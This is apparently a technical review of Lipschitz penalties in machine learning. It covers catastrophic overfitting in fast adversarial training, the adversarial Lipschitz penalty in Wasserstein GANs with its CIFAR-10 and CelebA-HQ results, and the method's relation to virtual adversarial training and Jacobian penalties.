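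Catastrophic overfitting is the best-documented case of training that makes its own search for worst-case inputs fail. It can occur in fast adversarial training, which uses the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a one-step attack that shifts every pixel by a fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss. *SORA* (2026) describes how, partway through training, robustness to multi-step attacks can fall to zero within a few epochs while robustness to the one-step attack rises rapidly.

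Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved a CIFAR-10 classifier every 100 batches to observe the collapse. Between two successive checkpoints, accuracy under a 10-step PGD attack fell from 44 to 11 per cent, while accuracy on clean images rose from 73 to 80 per cent. The cosine between the one-step and 10-step attack directions fell from 0.82 to 0.00, so the one-step search was now returning a direction perpendicular to the one the 10-step search found.

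The training loss did not reveal the collapse. Pan moved the weights in a straight line from a robust average of recent weights to the collapsed ones, recomputing the one-step attack along the way. The loss changed by at most 7.5 per cent, while robustness fell by 69 to 77 per cent. Even a slightly stronger test was misleading, since accuracy under a three-step attack rose to 86 per cent while the network was losing its robustness to the 10-step attack.

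Pan's own training method includes a term closely related to the adversarial Lipschitz penalty. It penalises the squared difference between the logits at a clean image and at the one-step attack on it. Dividing this by the squared length of the displacement would give a squared Lipschitz ratio with a target of zero. When the term was combined with a second one, which penalises the singular values of the whole batch's logit differences, training collapsed in two of four CIFAR-10 runs. Accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, was about 7.5 per cent in the collapsed runs and about 50.7 per cent in the others. Pan describes training with the squared difference alone as stable but less robust, so the collapses can't simply be attributed to the Lipschitz-like term, but they show that adding such a term is not enough to prevent collapse.

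It may also matter which point the difference is measured from. Terjék's penalty uses the clean sample. Pan warns that using the attack's random starting point instead rewards the network for flattening the direction that the attack uses. The evidence is mixed, since a run of that kind in the paper's appendix still reached 49.85 per cent under AutoAttack.

Terjék's search also draws its step length at random and starts from a random direction, both of which should make it harder to defeat than FGSM. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) names FGSM's fixed step length as the main cause of catastrophic overfitting. Random starts are only a partial remedy, according to *Improving Fast Adversarial Training with Prior-Guided Knowledge* (2023), because networks trained for longer can still collapse. *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training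 via LAW* (2023) traces the collapse to strong local non-linearity and proposes Lipschitz regularisation to reduce it.

Nobody appears to have tested whether the adversarial Lipschitz penalty causes this kind of failure. Terjék's count of violations uses the same one-step search, so it would not detect the failure. A proper test would compare the ratios found by the one-step search with those found by a much longer search from several starting points, throughout training. Pan's measurements suggest making this comparison every few dozen batches, since the steepest part of the collapse took only 75 batches.

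## What has the penalty achieved in generative adversarial networks?

On CIFAR-10, a Wasserstein network trained with the adversarial Lipschitz penalty scored better than almost every published competitor. Its advantage was smaller when the competing penalties were run in the same code, and on large images it scored clearly worse than a network trained with the ordinary gradient penalty.

### Two scores for generated images

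Researchers usually judge a generator by passing a large sample of its images through Inception, a network trained to classify photographs. The Inception Score uses the class probabilities. Let $p(y|x)$ be the probability of class $y$ for image $x$, and $p(y)$ the average of that probability over all generated images. Then

$$\text{IS}=\exp\Big(\mathbb{E}_x\,\text{KL}\big(p(y|x)\,\|\,p(y)\big)\Big).$$

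The Inception score is 1 if every image gets the same class probabilities, and 10 if the images are spread evenly over ten classes and the classifier is always certain. One perfect picture per class would be enough to reach 10, because the score is calculated without the real images. It is also higher for images the classifier was trained on. According to *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (2018), photographs from Inception's training set score 233 at 128 by 128 pixels, while held-out photographs from the same collection score 166.

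The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) does use the real images. It takes the activations of a late layer of Inception, summarises the real and the generated set by their means $\mu$ and covariance matrices $\Sigma$, and measures how far apart two Gaussian distributions with those values would be:

$$\text{FID}=\|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2+\operatorname{tr}\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big).$$

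With one feature, the FID is $(\mu_r-\mu_g)^2+(\sigma_r-\sigma_g)^2$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, and lower is better. Suppose the feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on real images, and the generator always produces the same image, whose feature is 0. The means agree, but the FID is 1 because the generated images don't vary.

Even two samples of real photographs have an FID above zero, because their means and covariances differ slightly. This FID falls as the samples grow, so two FIDs are comparable only if they are computed from the same number of images. *Mimicry* (2020), a library of reference implementations, stresses this point.

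### The CIFAR-10 result

Terjék took the residual networks of Gulrajani and colleagues, in which blocks of layers add their output to their input, and kept most of their training settings. Training ran for 100,000 generator steps with five critic steps each, on minibatches of 64 images. The penalty used $K=1$, $\lambda=100$, $\varepsilon$ drawn uniformly between 0.1 and 10, and one step of power iteration. Ten runs with different random seeds gave a mean Inception Score of 8.34 (standard deviation 0.06) and a mean FID of 12.96 (standard deviation 0.35), each computed from 50,000 images at the end of training.

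| Method | Inception Score | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Two-sided gradient penalty | 7.86 | 18.86 |
| One-sided gradient penalty | 8.02 | not given |
| Lipschitz GAN (penalty on the largest gradient) | 8.03 | 15.64 |
| Gradient penalty with the dropout term of Wei and colleagues | 8.12 | not given |
| Spectral normalisation | 8.22 | 21.70 |
| Banach Wasserstein GAN | 8.31 | 16.43 |
| Adversarial Lipschitz penalty | 8.34 | 12.96 |
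| Progressive GAN | 8.56 | not given |

Terjék called this the state of the art among methods that, unlike Progressive GAN, don't grow their networks in stages. The Inception Score is 0.03 higher than the Banach Wasserstein GAN's, a difference smaller than the standard deviation of either score. The FID is the stronger result, since lower is better and the next best score is 2.7 points higher.

However, all the figures except the adversarial penalty's come from other papers, and the FID for the two-sided gradient penalty doesn't come from the paper that proposed it. These papers used different networks, training times and evaluation methods, which can change an FID a lot. For spectral normalisation the table gives 21.70, but *PriorGAN* (2020) reports 13.78 for the same method on the same dataset, and *A Systematic Survey of Regularization and Normalization in GANs* reports 19.75. *PriorGAN*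 mentions as one cause that some papers compute the FID from 5,000 generated and 10,000 real images, while others use 50,000 of each, which gives lower values. The three figures for spectral normalisation span almost 8 points, which is more than the adversarial penalty's lead of about 6 over the two-sided gradient penalty.

### Comparisons in the same code

A fairer comparison uses the same networks and evaluation for both penalties. Terjék did this with the one-sided gradient penalty, whose best final scores were an Inception Score of 8.01 and an FID of 15.42. The adversarial penalty's average scores were better than these by 0.33 and 2.5, respectively.

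The *Systematic Survey* provides an independent comparison of seven penalties on CIFAR-10.

| Penalty | Inception Score | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Lipschitz penalty | 8.247 | 14.19 |
| One-sided gradient penalty | 7.98 | 15.85 |
| Zero-centred, at real and generated samples | 8.013 | 15.87 |
| Zero-centred, on lines between samples | 7.957 | 16.08 |
| Two-sided gradient penalty | 7.869 | 16.62 |
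| Zero-centred, largest gradient only | 7.908 | 17.97 |
| Two-sided, largest gradient only | 7.956 | 18.43 |

A zero-centred penalty pushes the gradient norm towards 0 instead of 1. The survey describes it as the best performer, but the adversarial penalty ranks first on both scores in the survey's table. The two penalties that penalise only the steepest sampled point have the worst FIDs, which suggests that spreading the penalty over many samples, as the adversarial penalty does, helps.

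The survey's results warrant caution because it doesn't report variation between runs. It also writes the adversarial penalty as a two-sided gradient penalty at real and generated samples, so its code may not have measured Lipschitz ratios between pairs of points.

*Moreau-Yosida f-divergences* later narrowed the gap with a new implementation that used the same residual architecture and the one-sided gradient penalty. It reached an Inception score of 8.09 and an FID of 13.40. The adversarial penalty's FID is still better by 0.44, but that is little more than its standard deviation between runs. The paper doesn't include a new run of the adversarial penalty, so it is unclear whether its results would have improved too. The adversarial penalty probably has a modest advantage on CIFAR-10, but careful implementation of the gradient penalty seems to close much of the gap.

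### Better images from a critic that is too steep

The critic that produced the good scores violated the constraint, since its gradient norm settled near 5 when the target was 1. This may not matter, because a critic that is too steep by the same factor everywhere only multiplies the estimated distance by that factor, which doesn't change which generator minimises it.

Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Training Wasserstein GANs without gradient penalties*, found that standard methods also failed to enforce the Lipschitz constraint. Their own algorithm, built on a formula from optimal transport theory, enforced it, estimated the Wasserstein distance accurately and produced competitive images. But an accurate distance is evidently not what makes a generator good. The *Systematic Survey* describes another study in which a method based on the same formula estimated the distance much better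 than a gradient penalty did but produced worse images.

A looser constraint may even help. In one experiment in *Moreau-Yosida f-divergences*, halving the parameter that controls the strength of the Lipschitz penalty lowered the FID from 14.75 to 13.33. *Towards Generalized Implementation of Wasserstein Distance in GANs* (2020) also attributes its improvement over earlier Wasserstein networks to a relaxed constraint. Looseness could explain part of the adversarial penalty's success, but probably not all of it. In Terjék's runs, the one-sided gradient penalty with $\lambda=0.1$ produced an equally steep critic, but its best final scores were only 8.01 and 15.42.

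The critic trained on pairs may have been flatter over longer distances than the other critic. *GraN-GAN* (2021), by contrast, rescales the critic's output so that the gradient norm at every sample is within a millionth of 0.83, but it does not limit the Lipschitz ratio between distant points.

### The loss function and the Lipschitz target

Whether a steep critic does harm also depends on the loss function that turns its scores into a training signal. *How does Lipschitz Regularization Influence GAN Training?* (Qin, Mitra and Wonka, 2020) first bounds the range of possible scores. The two images furthest apart are pure black and pure white. With pixel values between −1 and 1, their distance at CIFAR-10's size is $\sqrt{12\times32\times32}\approx111$, so the scores of a $K$-Lipschitz critic cannot differ by more than $111K$. A small $K$ therefore confines the scores to a short interval, over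 which any smooth loss function is nearly a straight line.

The slope of the non-saturating loss used in the original generative adversarial networks lies between −1 and 0, depending on the score. On a dataset of faces, a weak constraint let the slope range over that whole interval, so some images gave the networks almost no signal. A strong constraint kept the slope between −0.502 and −0.498, which made the loss nearly linear. The Wasserstein loss is exactly linear whatever the constraint.

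Qin and colleagues varied the constraint by using spectral normalisation and scaling every normalised layer by a constant $k$, which multiplies the bound on the critic's Lipschitz constant by $k$ for each layer. The table gives FIDs on CIFAR-10.

| Loss function | k = 0.2 | k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein | 29.20 | 21.75 | 21.63 | 23.36 |
| Non-saturating | 29.23 | 15.81 | 41.04 | 48.03 |
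| Least squares | 28.04 | 17.30 | 33.53 | 349.35 |
| Cosine | 29.45 | 15.88 | 309.96 | 370.13 |

A cosine loss, which is not normally used for training, works as well as the standard losses at $k=1$ but fails completely at $k=5$. The Wasserstein loss's results hardly change between $k=1$ and $k=50$. A further test separated two effects of the constraint, which flattens the critic and keeps the loss almost linear. With $k=50$, Qin and colleagues multiplied the scores by $10^{-25}$ before applying each of the other losses, and corrected for the change of scale afterwards. This made the losses linear without making the critic any flatter. All of them then trained normally, with FIDs between 21.5 and 23.7. For these losses, the main benefit of a Lipschitz constraint was therefore to keep the scores in a range where the loss is almost linear.

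This fits Terjék's result that a Wasserstein critic with a gradient norm of 5 can train a good generator. It also means that the result may not carry over to other losses, where a norm that high could ruin training. Terjék tested the penalty only with the Wasserstein loss. The comparison isn't exact, because multiplying the layers makes a critic steeper over all distances, whereas Terjék's critic was steep mainly over short ones.

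The choice of loss may also matter more than the choice of penalty. At $k=1$, the non-saturating loss beat the Wasserstein loss by 6 FID points. Qin and colleagues took only one critic step per generator step, which may have disadvantaged the Wasserstein loss, but *Moreau-Yosida f-divergences* reports a similar result with five. Most of the other measures it tried gave lower FIDs than the Wasserstein distance under the same settings. The lowest FID, 11.57, came from a variant of the Jensen–Shannon divergence with a penalty based on gradient norms, compared with 12.96 for the adversarial penalty, although 11.57 is the best of several dozen configurations.

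### Faces at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels

Terjék also replaced the gradient penalty with the adversarial penalty in the official code of Progressive GAN and trained it on CelebA-HQ, a set of high-resolution photographs of celebrities. The best FID during training was 14.65, worse than the 8.69 achieved with the original gradient penalty. Terjék suggested that the code's other settings had been tuned for the gradient penalty, which is plausible, but no later experiment has tested this.

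The settings did not transfer from CIFAR-10 to the faces. The best $\lambda$ on the faces was 0.1, a value at which training on CIFAR-10 had diverged. Under Adler and Lunz's rule of thumb, $\lambda$ grows with the norm of an image, so it would have been about 32 times larger than on CIFAR-10, because these images have 1,024 times as many pixel values. The penalty will probably need tuning again for each new dataset.

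### Spectral normalisation and the ring

Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues (2018), in *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks*, proposed dividing each layer's weight matrix by its spectral norm, which requires the least computation of the main alternatives. This method also uses power iteration, but on the weights instead of the images, so each layer needs only one estimate of the norm for the whole minibatch. The estimate also carries over from one training step to the next, because the weights change slowly.

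The method needs no penalty weight, but it often makes the critic flatter than necessary. For example, it divides both layers of the two-unit network for $|x|$ by $\sqrt2$, which turns the function into $|x|/2$ and reduces its steepest slope from 1 to 0.5.

Terjék's toy problem with two inputs makes such effects visible. The target function on the square from −4 to 4 is 0 inside a ring, between radius 1 and radius 2, and 1 everywhere else. It jumps at both edges of the ring, so no 1-Lipschitz function can match it. If $\rho$ is the distance from the centre, Terjék gives the best 1-Lipschitz approximation as

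$$\hat f(\rho)=\begin{cases}1 & \rho\le0.5\\ 1.5-\rho & 0.5<\rho\le1.5\\ \rho-1.5 & 1.5<\rho\le2.5\\ 1 & \rho>2.5.\end{cases}$$

(The exact optimum for squared error lies a few hundredths of a unit closer to the centre, because the area at a given radius grows with the radius, but this does not affect the comparison.) The gradient norm of this function is 1 between radius 0.5 and 2.5, except at the bottom of the valley, and 0 elsewhere. A good Lipschitz method should reproduce that pattern, which matters for a critic because the generator learns from the critic's gradient.

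The networks had three hidden layers of 20, 40 and 20 units, with and without batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's values across a minibatch. Terjék compared maps of their gradient norms by eye.

| Method | Without batch normalisation | With batch normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | fits the target, but the gradients look nothing like the best answer | somewhat closer |
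| Spectral normalisation | very smooth, with gradient norms far below 1 | only slightly better than no regularisation |
| One-sided gradient penalty | good at the highest weight tried | highly irregular |
| Adversarial Lipschitz penalty | similar to the gradient penalty | much smoother than the gradient penalty |

The similarity in the first column is unsurprising because the very short displacements in this test made the adversarial penalty practically a one-sided gradient penalty. The two methods give different results only in the networks with batch normalisation. Terjék did not intend the example as a ranking, and it contains no numerical scores.

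Spectral normalisation also suits some losses better than others. When *(f,Γ)-Divergences* (2020) replaced the gradient penalty with spectral normalisation, all the losses tested did worse and the Wasserstein loss did especially badly, although the architecture had not been tuned for the change.

### Why batch normalisation defeats the gradient penalty

Batch normalisation subtracts the minibatch mean from a unit's value for each image, divides by the minibatch standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and shift. For example, if the unit's values for three images are 1, 2 and 3, the normalised values are −1.22, 0 and 1.22. If the third value rises to 6, the normalised values become −0.93, −0.46 and 1.39, so those for the first two images change even though the images are the same.

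With batch normalisation, a critic's score for one image depends on the other images in the batch. Gulrajani and colleagues describe such a critic as a function from a whole batch of inputs to a whole batch of outputs. A gradient penalty is not valid for this kind of function because it treats each input separately, so they left batch normalisation out of their critics. They recommended layer normalisation instead, which uses the mean and standard deviation across the units for a single image.

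The usual way of computing gradients makes the problem worse. Software typically sums the minibatch's scores and differentiates the sum with respect to each image. This gives the correct gradients if each score depends only on its own image. With batch normalisation, an image's gradient also includes the image's effect on all the other scores. In the example above, the three normalised values always add up to 0. If they were the critic's scores, every gradient computed this way would be 0, however strongly each score depended on its own image.

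Terjék trained the CIFAR-10 network with batch normalisation in the critic. With the gradient penalty, the best Inception Score at any point in training was 6.29. With the adversarial penalty it was 8.71, compared with 8.59 without batch normalisation. The difference between 8.71 and 8.59 is too small to show that batch normalisation helped, particularly since *Towards Generalized Implementation of Wasserstein Distance in GANs* describes the Inception Score as "remarkably unstable during training". The gap between 6.29 and 8.71 is too large to attribute to this instability.

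Terjék left open why the adversarial penalty has an advantage with batch normalisation. One plausible reason is that it runs the critic twice and uses the actual change in each image's score. Influences between images can still distort that change, but they can't cancel out in a sum, because the penalty takes the absolute change for each image. The ring example supports this explanation, because the advantage appeared there even though the displacements were too short for the penalty to benefit from comparing more distant points.

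This finding has limited practical value, because critics have little need for batch normalisation. In the *Systematic Survey*'s CIFAR-10 test, a network with no normalisation in the discriminator had an FID of 40.91, and batch normalisation improved this only to 37.63. Layer normalisation reached 19.21, slightly better than spectral normalisation at 19.75. Terjék compared the adversarial penalty with a gradient penalty plus batch normalisation, a combination Gulrajani and colleagues had advised against, but not with a gradient penalty plus layer normalisation, which they had recommended.

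### Use since 2019

The idea of penalising a critic's response to perturbed images has spread more widely than this particular penalty. *A New Perspective on Stabilizing GANs training* (2020) trains the discriminator directly on perturbed images. A small perturbation of length $\varepsilon$ along the gradient changes the score by about $\varepsilon$ times the gradient norm, so the method acts as a zero-centred gradient penalty while the discriminator judges images correctly. When the discriminator misjudges a generated image, the method relaxes the limit on the gradient norm.

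Consistency regularisation changes an image in ways that leave its content intact, such as flipping it horizontally or shifting it by a few pixels, and penalises any difference in the score. Unlike the adversarial penalty, it needs no search. The *Systematic Survey* reports that it lowered the CIFAR-10 FID of BigGAN, a large network that receives the class label as an input, from 14.73 to 11.48, and that an improved version reached 9.21.

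None of the five leading generators in the survey used the adversarial Lipschitz penalty. Progressive GAN used the two-sided gradient penalty, AutoGAN used spectral normalisation, and the versions of BigGAN and StyleGAN2 used zero-centred gradient penalties, which BigGAN combined with spectral normalisation.

Diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise step by step, have since largely replaced generative adversarial networks in general image generation. Wasserstein networks are still used for more specialised tasks, almost always with a gradient penalty. *CANMentor* (2026) used such a network to help detect intrusions into the internal networks of cars, and *Forecasting Voltage Time Series under Anomalies Using a WGAN Model* (2026) used one to predict voltages. A primer, *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026), teaches the gradient penalty as the successor to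 weight clipping. *Revisiting GAN with Bayes-Optimal Discrimination* (2025) describes penalising the gradient at points on lines between real and generated samples as the most common choice, and the paper's default critic still omits batch normalisation.

Convenience probably explains much of this. The gradient penalty often works with the weight of 10 that Gulrajani and colleagues recommended in 2017. The adversarial penalty requires choosing a range of lengths as well as a weight, and the weights Terjék used for two image datasets differed by a factor of a thousand.

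## How is it related to virtual adversarial training and adversarial training?

The adversarial Lipschitz penalty, virtual adversarial training and adversarial training all search near each training input for a damaging perturbation and train the network to withstand it. They differ mainly in what the search maximises. Terjék derived virtual adversarial training from the Lipschitz penalty, and Roth and colleagues proved that one form of adversarial training is a penalty on the Jacobian. Both results assume conditions that often don't hold in ordinary training.

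### The objective of virtual adversarial training

Let $p(x;\theta)$ be the class probabilities that a network with weights $\theta$ assigns to input $x$. Ordinary adversarial training looks for the perturbation that moves these probabilities furthest from the correct label. An unlabelled image has no correct label, so Miyato and colleagues put the network's own current prediction in its place, which is why they call the method "virtual". The training objective is

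$$\text{loss on labelled data}+\alpha\,\frac1N\sum_{x}\max_{\|r\|\le\varepsilon}\text{KL}\big(p(x;\hat\theta)\,\|\,p(x+r;\theta)\big).$$

The sum covers all $N$ inputs, labelled and unlabelled. The symbol $\hat\theta$ stands for the current weights, treated as constants, so a training step moves the prediction at $x+r$ towards the current prediction at $x$.

In their benchmark experiments, Miyato and colleagues kept $\alpha=1$ and tuned only $\varepsilon$. For small $\varepsilon$, the maximum divergence is about $\frac12\varepsilon^2\lambda_1$, where $\lambda_1$ is the largest eigenvalue of the divergence's Hessian, so only the product $\alpha\varepsilon^2$ matters. But the best $\varepsilon$ was not small. On CIFAR-10, images perturbed by that amount were "on the verge of total corruption", so the formula is only a rough guide in practice.

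### Deriving it from the Lipschitz penalty

Terjék starts from the adversarial Lipschitz penalty,

$$\max\Big\{0,\ \max_{r\ne0}\frac{d_Y\big(f(x),f(x+r)\big)}{\|r\|}-K\Big\}.$$

Setting $K=0$ leaves the largest ratio itself, because a ratio is never negative. The next step limits $\|r\|$ to at most $\varepsilon$ and assumes that the largest ratio occurs at full length. The denominator is then always $\varepsilon$, and the penalty becomes

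$$\frac1\varepsilon\max_{\|r\|\le\varepsilon}d_Y\big(f(x),f(x+r)\big).$$

The weight of the penalty can absorb the factor $1/\varepsilon$. If $f$ returns class probabilities and $d_Y$ is the KL divergence, this is the penalty of virtual adversarial training. The first step is exact, but it changes the aim, because with $K=0$ every non-constant function is penalised. The other steps are approximations.

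The KL divergence is not a metric, and Terjék suggests replacing it with one, such as the Hellinger distance. The choice affects how the penalty scales. If the probability of one of two classes rises along a line from 0.5 to 0.6 and then to 0.7, the KL divergence is 0.020 for the first step and 0.023 for the second, but 0.087 from 0.5 to 0.7, about twice the sum. For a short displacement $r$, the KL divergence grows with the square of the length of $r$, so its ratio to that length shrinks to zero as $r$ does, however steep the network is.

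The squared Hellinger distance, $\frac12\sum_i(\sqrt{p_i}-\sqrt{q_i})^2$, is about a quarter of the KL divergence when $p$ and $q$ are close. For small $\varepsilon$, the virtual adversarial training penalty is therefore about $4\varepsilon^2$ times the square of the local Lipschitz constant, measured with the Hellinger distance between outputs. It therefore resembles the squared Lipschitz penalty, whereas the derivation starts from the unsquared one.

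The assumption about full length fails for a classifier with a sharp boundary. Suppose a network gives the correct class a probability of 0.99 at $x$ and switches abruptly to 0.01 beyond a certain distance, and let $\varepsilon=8$, the value Terjék used when replicating virtual adversarial training on CIFAR-10. The KL divergence across the boundary is 4.5 whether the boundary is 0.5 or 7 away, so virtual adversarial training penalises both equally, although the nearer one is much more dangerous. The largest Lipschitz ratio, again with the Hellinger distance, is 1.79 for the nearer boundary and 0.13 for the farther one. If the prediction switches back further out, the largest change lies inside the ball, and a search that always uses the full length can miss it. Drawing the length at random, as the adversarial Lipschitz penalty does, gives some protection against this.

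Lastly, virtual adversarial training treats the clean prediction as a constant, which Terjék calls an implementation detail. This changes the gradient of the penalty but not its value. Suppose $f(x)=w\cdot x$ with $w=(3,4)$, the sample is at $(-1,-1)$, and the penalty is the squared difference in output. For $r=(0.3,0.4)$, differentiating both outputs with respect to $w$ gives the gradient $(1.5,2)$, so a descent step makes $f$ flatter. Holding $f(x)$ constant gives $(-3.5,-3)$, so the step makes $f$ steeper. With the opposite displacement, $-r$, the second gradient becomes $(6.5,7)$. The search returns $r$ and $-r$ equally often here, and the average of the two gradients is again $(1.5,2)$. Holding $f(x)$ constant therefore adds noise but no bias in this linear case, which supports Terjék's description. The gradients may not average out this way for nonlinear functions, and Terjék found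 the choice important when a classifier had few labels.

The version of the Lipschitz penalty that worked best in that experiment also departs from the definition, since it used the mean squared difference between logits, which is not a metric either. It set $K=0$ and drew lengths between 1 and 10.

### When adversarial training is a penalty on the Jacobian

Adversarial training usually finds its perturbations by projected gradient ascent. Each step moves the perturbed input $x^*$ in the direction that raises the attack's loss and, if the result lies outside the allowed ball, projects it back onto the ball. Roth and colleagues studied the case in which the attack's loss is the distance between clean and perturbed logits, $\|f(x)-f(x^*)\|_q$. They proved that training on such perturbations is equivalent to penalising the operator norm of the Jacobian,

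$$\|J(x)\|_{p,q}=\max_{\|v\|_p=1}\|J(x)v\|_q,$$

where $p$ is the norm that limits the perturbation. With $p=q=2$ this is the spectral norm. The theorem covers every combination of $p$ and $q$ from 1, 2 and $\infty$, and has two conditions.

The ball around $x$ must lie within one linear region of the ReLU network, where the same units stay active. The Jacobian is then constant throughout the ball, so $f(x^*)-f(x)$ equals $J(x)(x^*-x)$ exactly, and

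$$\max_{\|x^*-x\|_p\le\varepsilon}\|f(x)-f(x^*)\|_q=\varepsilon\,\|J(x)\|_{p,q}.$$

Under this condition, the Lipschitz ratio in a given direction is also the same for perturbations of every length. With Euclidean norms and $K=0$, the adversarial Lipschitz penalty on the logits is therefore also the spectral norm, and the two methods differ only by the factor $\varepsilon$.

The step size of the ascent must also tend to infinity. An ordinary step adds the new direction to the current perturbation, so the result still depends on the previous position. With an infinitely large step, that position no longer matters, and the projection places the point at distance $\varepsilon$ in the new direction, as the rescaling in power iteration does. For $J=\operatorname{diag}(3,1)$ and a start at 45° to the best direction, one step of projected gradient ascent with $\varepsilon=1$ and a step size of 1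 reduces the angle only to 26°, compared with 6.3° for power iteration, though further steps would reduce it more.

Because the proof matches the two procedures update by update, it also applies to combinations of norms for which finding the true maximum is NP-hard. In those cases, adversarial training and the operator-norm penalty can converge to the same poor direction.

The attack's loss is a more serious restriction, because adversarial training normally uses the cross-entropy loss with the correct label. Consider a classifier with two logits, $5x_1$ and $5x_1+x_2$. The logits change fastest almost exactly along $x_1$, but this moves both by the same amount and leaves the class probabilities unchanged. A cross-entropy attack moves along $x_2$ instead, because only $x_2$ affects the probabilities. A penalty on distances between logits would mostly restrict changes along $x_1$, which are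 harmless. The theorem is therefore of little use for a classifier like this one, and experiments would have to show whether real classifiers resemble it.

### The CIFAR-10 experiments

Roth and colleagues trained a seven-layer convolutional network in four ways: normally, with adversarial training, with a penalty on the spectral norm of the Jacobian at each training image, and with a global penalty on the spectral norms of the weight matrices. Their attacks used cross-entropy and ten steps of finite size, so the experiments test whether the correspondence still holds when the theorem's conditions are not met exactly.

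The penalty on the Jacobian can take the form $\frac\lambda2\|f(x+\varepsilon v)-f(x)\|^2$, where $v$ is a direction found by power iteration. Roth and colleagues found this form slightly more stable numerically than computing the singular value directly, and they list $\varepsilon=1.75$ among their settings. This is a squared adversarial Lipschitz penalty on the logits, except that the perturbation has a fixed length and the target Lipschitz constant is zero, so their experiments come close to testing Terjék's method on a classifier.

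They tuned the penalties so that accuracy on clean images fell about as much as it did under adversarial training. Accuracy on these images was 93.5 per cent after normal training, 83.6 after adversarial training, 84.6 with the Jacobian penalty and 81.5 with the global penalty.

To see how training had changed the networks, they computed all the singular values of the Jacobian of the last hidden layer at 200 test images and at attacked copies of them. Adversarial training and the Jacobian penalty both reduced the singular values substantially, while the global penalty left them almost the same as after normal training. The attacks' perturbations also aligned strongly with the top singular vectors and less with lower-ranked ones. Real attacks on these networks therefore followed the directions of greatest stretch, even though they used the cross-entropy loss, but the alignment weakened as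 the perturbations grew longer.

Accuracy under attack followed the same pattern. Adversarial training and the Jacobian penalty gave nearly the same accuracy across perturbation sizes, far above that of normal training. The same held for a larger network, a Wide ResNet, on which the two methods reached clean accuracies of 91.8 and 91.3 per cent. The global penalty barely improved robustness, although it lowered clean accuracy by 12 points, and using ten power iterations per training step instead of one made no difference.

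Roth and colleagues explain this failure with an ideal robust classifier, which is almost constant within each class and changes sharply in the empty space between classes. A global penalty mainly penalises those harmless changes, while a penalty at the training images does not affect them. Their measurements fit this explanation, since adversarial training and the Jacobian penalty enlarged the linear regions around test images but not those around random points in input space.

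The larger linear regions help explain why the correspondence held at perturbation sizes far beyond the theorem's guarantee. After either kind of robust training, the Jacobian stayed roughly constant across the whole ball used in training. It varied in a normally trained network, so the two methods may behave differently early in training and more alike later. The matching curves show only that the methods were about equally robust to the attacks tried, most of which took ten steps.

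### Why one iteration can be enough for a critic but not for a classifier

According to Roth and colleagues, training against a one-step attack protects poorly against attacks with many steps, because one step does not generally find the top singular vector. A backward pass through the network turns an output direction $u$ into the input direction $J^{\mathsf T}u$. If $u$ is the output direction for the largest singular value, a single backward pass gives the worst perturbation. But a one-step attack takes $u$ from the gradient of the loss, which depends on the label and the predicted probabilities. Finding the right $u$ usually takes several forward and backward passes.

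This difficulty does not arise for a critic, which has only one output. One iteration is enough in Terjék's image experiments, but because those experiments use a critic, they give no reason to expect the same for a classifier with ten logits.

Miyato and colleagues found one iteration sufficient for ten-class classifiers, but they judged this by accuracy on clean images. Their search has an advantage over using the gradient of the loss, because its forward pass turns the output direction towards the larger singular values before the backward pass. For example, if one singular value is 3 and the other nine are 1, a backward pass from an output direction with equal components finds an input direction that is stretched by a factor of only 2.24, compared with 2.86 after one full step of power iteration.

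Roth and colleagues tried between 1 and 50 iterations for their own penalty and reported their best-performing models, which used ten. Someone who wants robustness from an adversarial Lipschitz penalty on a classifier should probably use more than one iteration.

### Penalising every sample or only the worst

So far every search has looked for the worst perturbation of one sample, and the training loss has averaged the results over many samples. One could instead penalise only the steepest sample. Finlay, Oberman and Abbasi (2018), in *Improved Robustness to Adversarial Examples Using Lipschitz Regularization of the Loss*, combined the two approaches in one objective:

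$$\mathbb E[\ell(x)]+\varepsilon\,\mathbb E\|\nabla\ell(x)\|_*+\lambda\max_x\|\nabla\ell(x)\|_*.$$

Here $\ell(x)$ is the network's loss at $x$, and $\|\cdot\|_*$ measures how much the loss can rise per unit of perturbation in the attack's norm. For Euclidean attacks it is the ordinary length of the gradient.

The middle term describes one-step adversarial training. Moving a distance $\varepsilon$ in the steepest direction raises the loss by $\varepsilon\|\nabla\ell(x)\|_*$, with an error of order $\varepsilon^2$. Finlay and colleagues identify the average of $\|\nabla\ell(x)\|_*$ with total variation, a measure from image processing that allows sharp edges. The last term estimates the loss function's Lipschitz constant. In training they take the maximum over a minibatch, so the estimate is always an underestimate.

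A function on the interval from 0 to 1 that rises linearly from 0 to 1 over a stretch of width $w$, and is flat elsewhere, shows the difference between penalising the average slope and penalising the maximum. Its slope is $1/w$ on a fraction $w$ of the interval, so the average slope is 1 whatever the width. The Lipschitz constant is $1/w$, which is 10 for a width of 0.1 and 100 for a width of 0.01. A penalty on the average therefore does nothing to prevent a jump, while a penalty on the maximum becomes very large when the jump is narrow.

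The adversarial Lipschitz penalty averages over samples, but its behaviour depends on whether it is squared. With $K=1$, short displacements and evenly spread samples, reducing the width in this function from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the plain penalty from 0.9 to 0.99 and the squared penalty from 8.1 to 98. The plain form is therefore close to total variation, while the squared form, which Terjék used for critics, acts more like a penalty on the Lipschitz constant. All of these penalties miss a jump so narrow that no sample or displacement reaches it.

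Finlay and colleagues tested the terms separately and together on CIFAR-10. The table shows the percentage error rates of their largest network, a 34-layer ResNeXt, under Euclidean PGD attacks of radius 0.1 and 1.5.

| Training | Clean | Radius 0.1 | Radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 4.07 | 53.98 | 100 |
| Maximum only | 4.28 | 19.13 | 100 |
| Average only | 3.58 | 13.54 | 99.92 |
| Average and maximum | 4.13 | 12.52 | 99.89 |
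| Saturating layer only | 4.05 | 23.97 | 87.75 |
| Maximum and saturating layer | 4.18 | 19.64 | 78.42 |
| Average, maximum and saturating layer | 4.08 | 12.12 | 78.59 |

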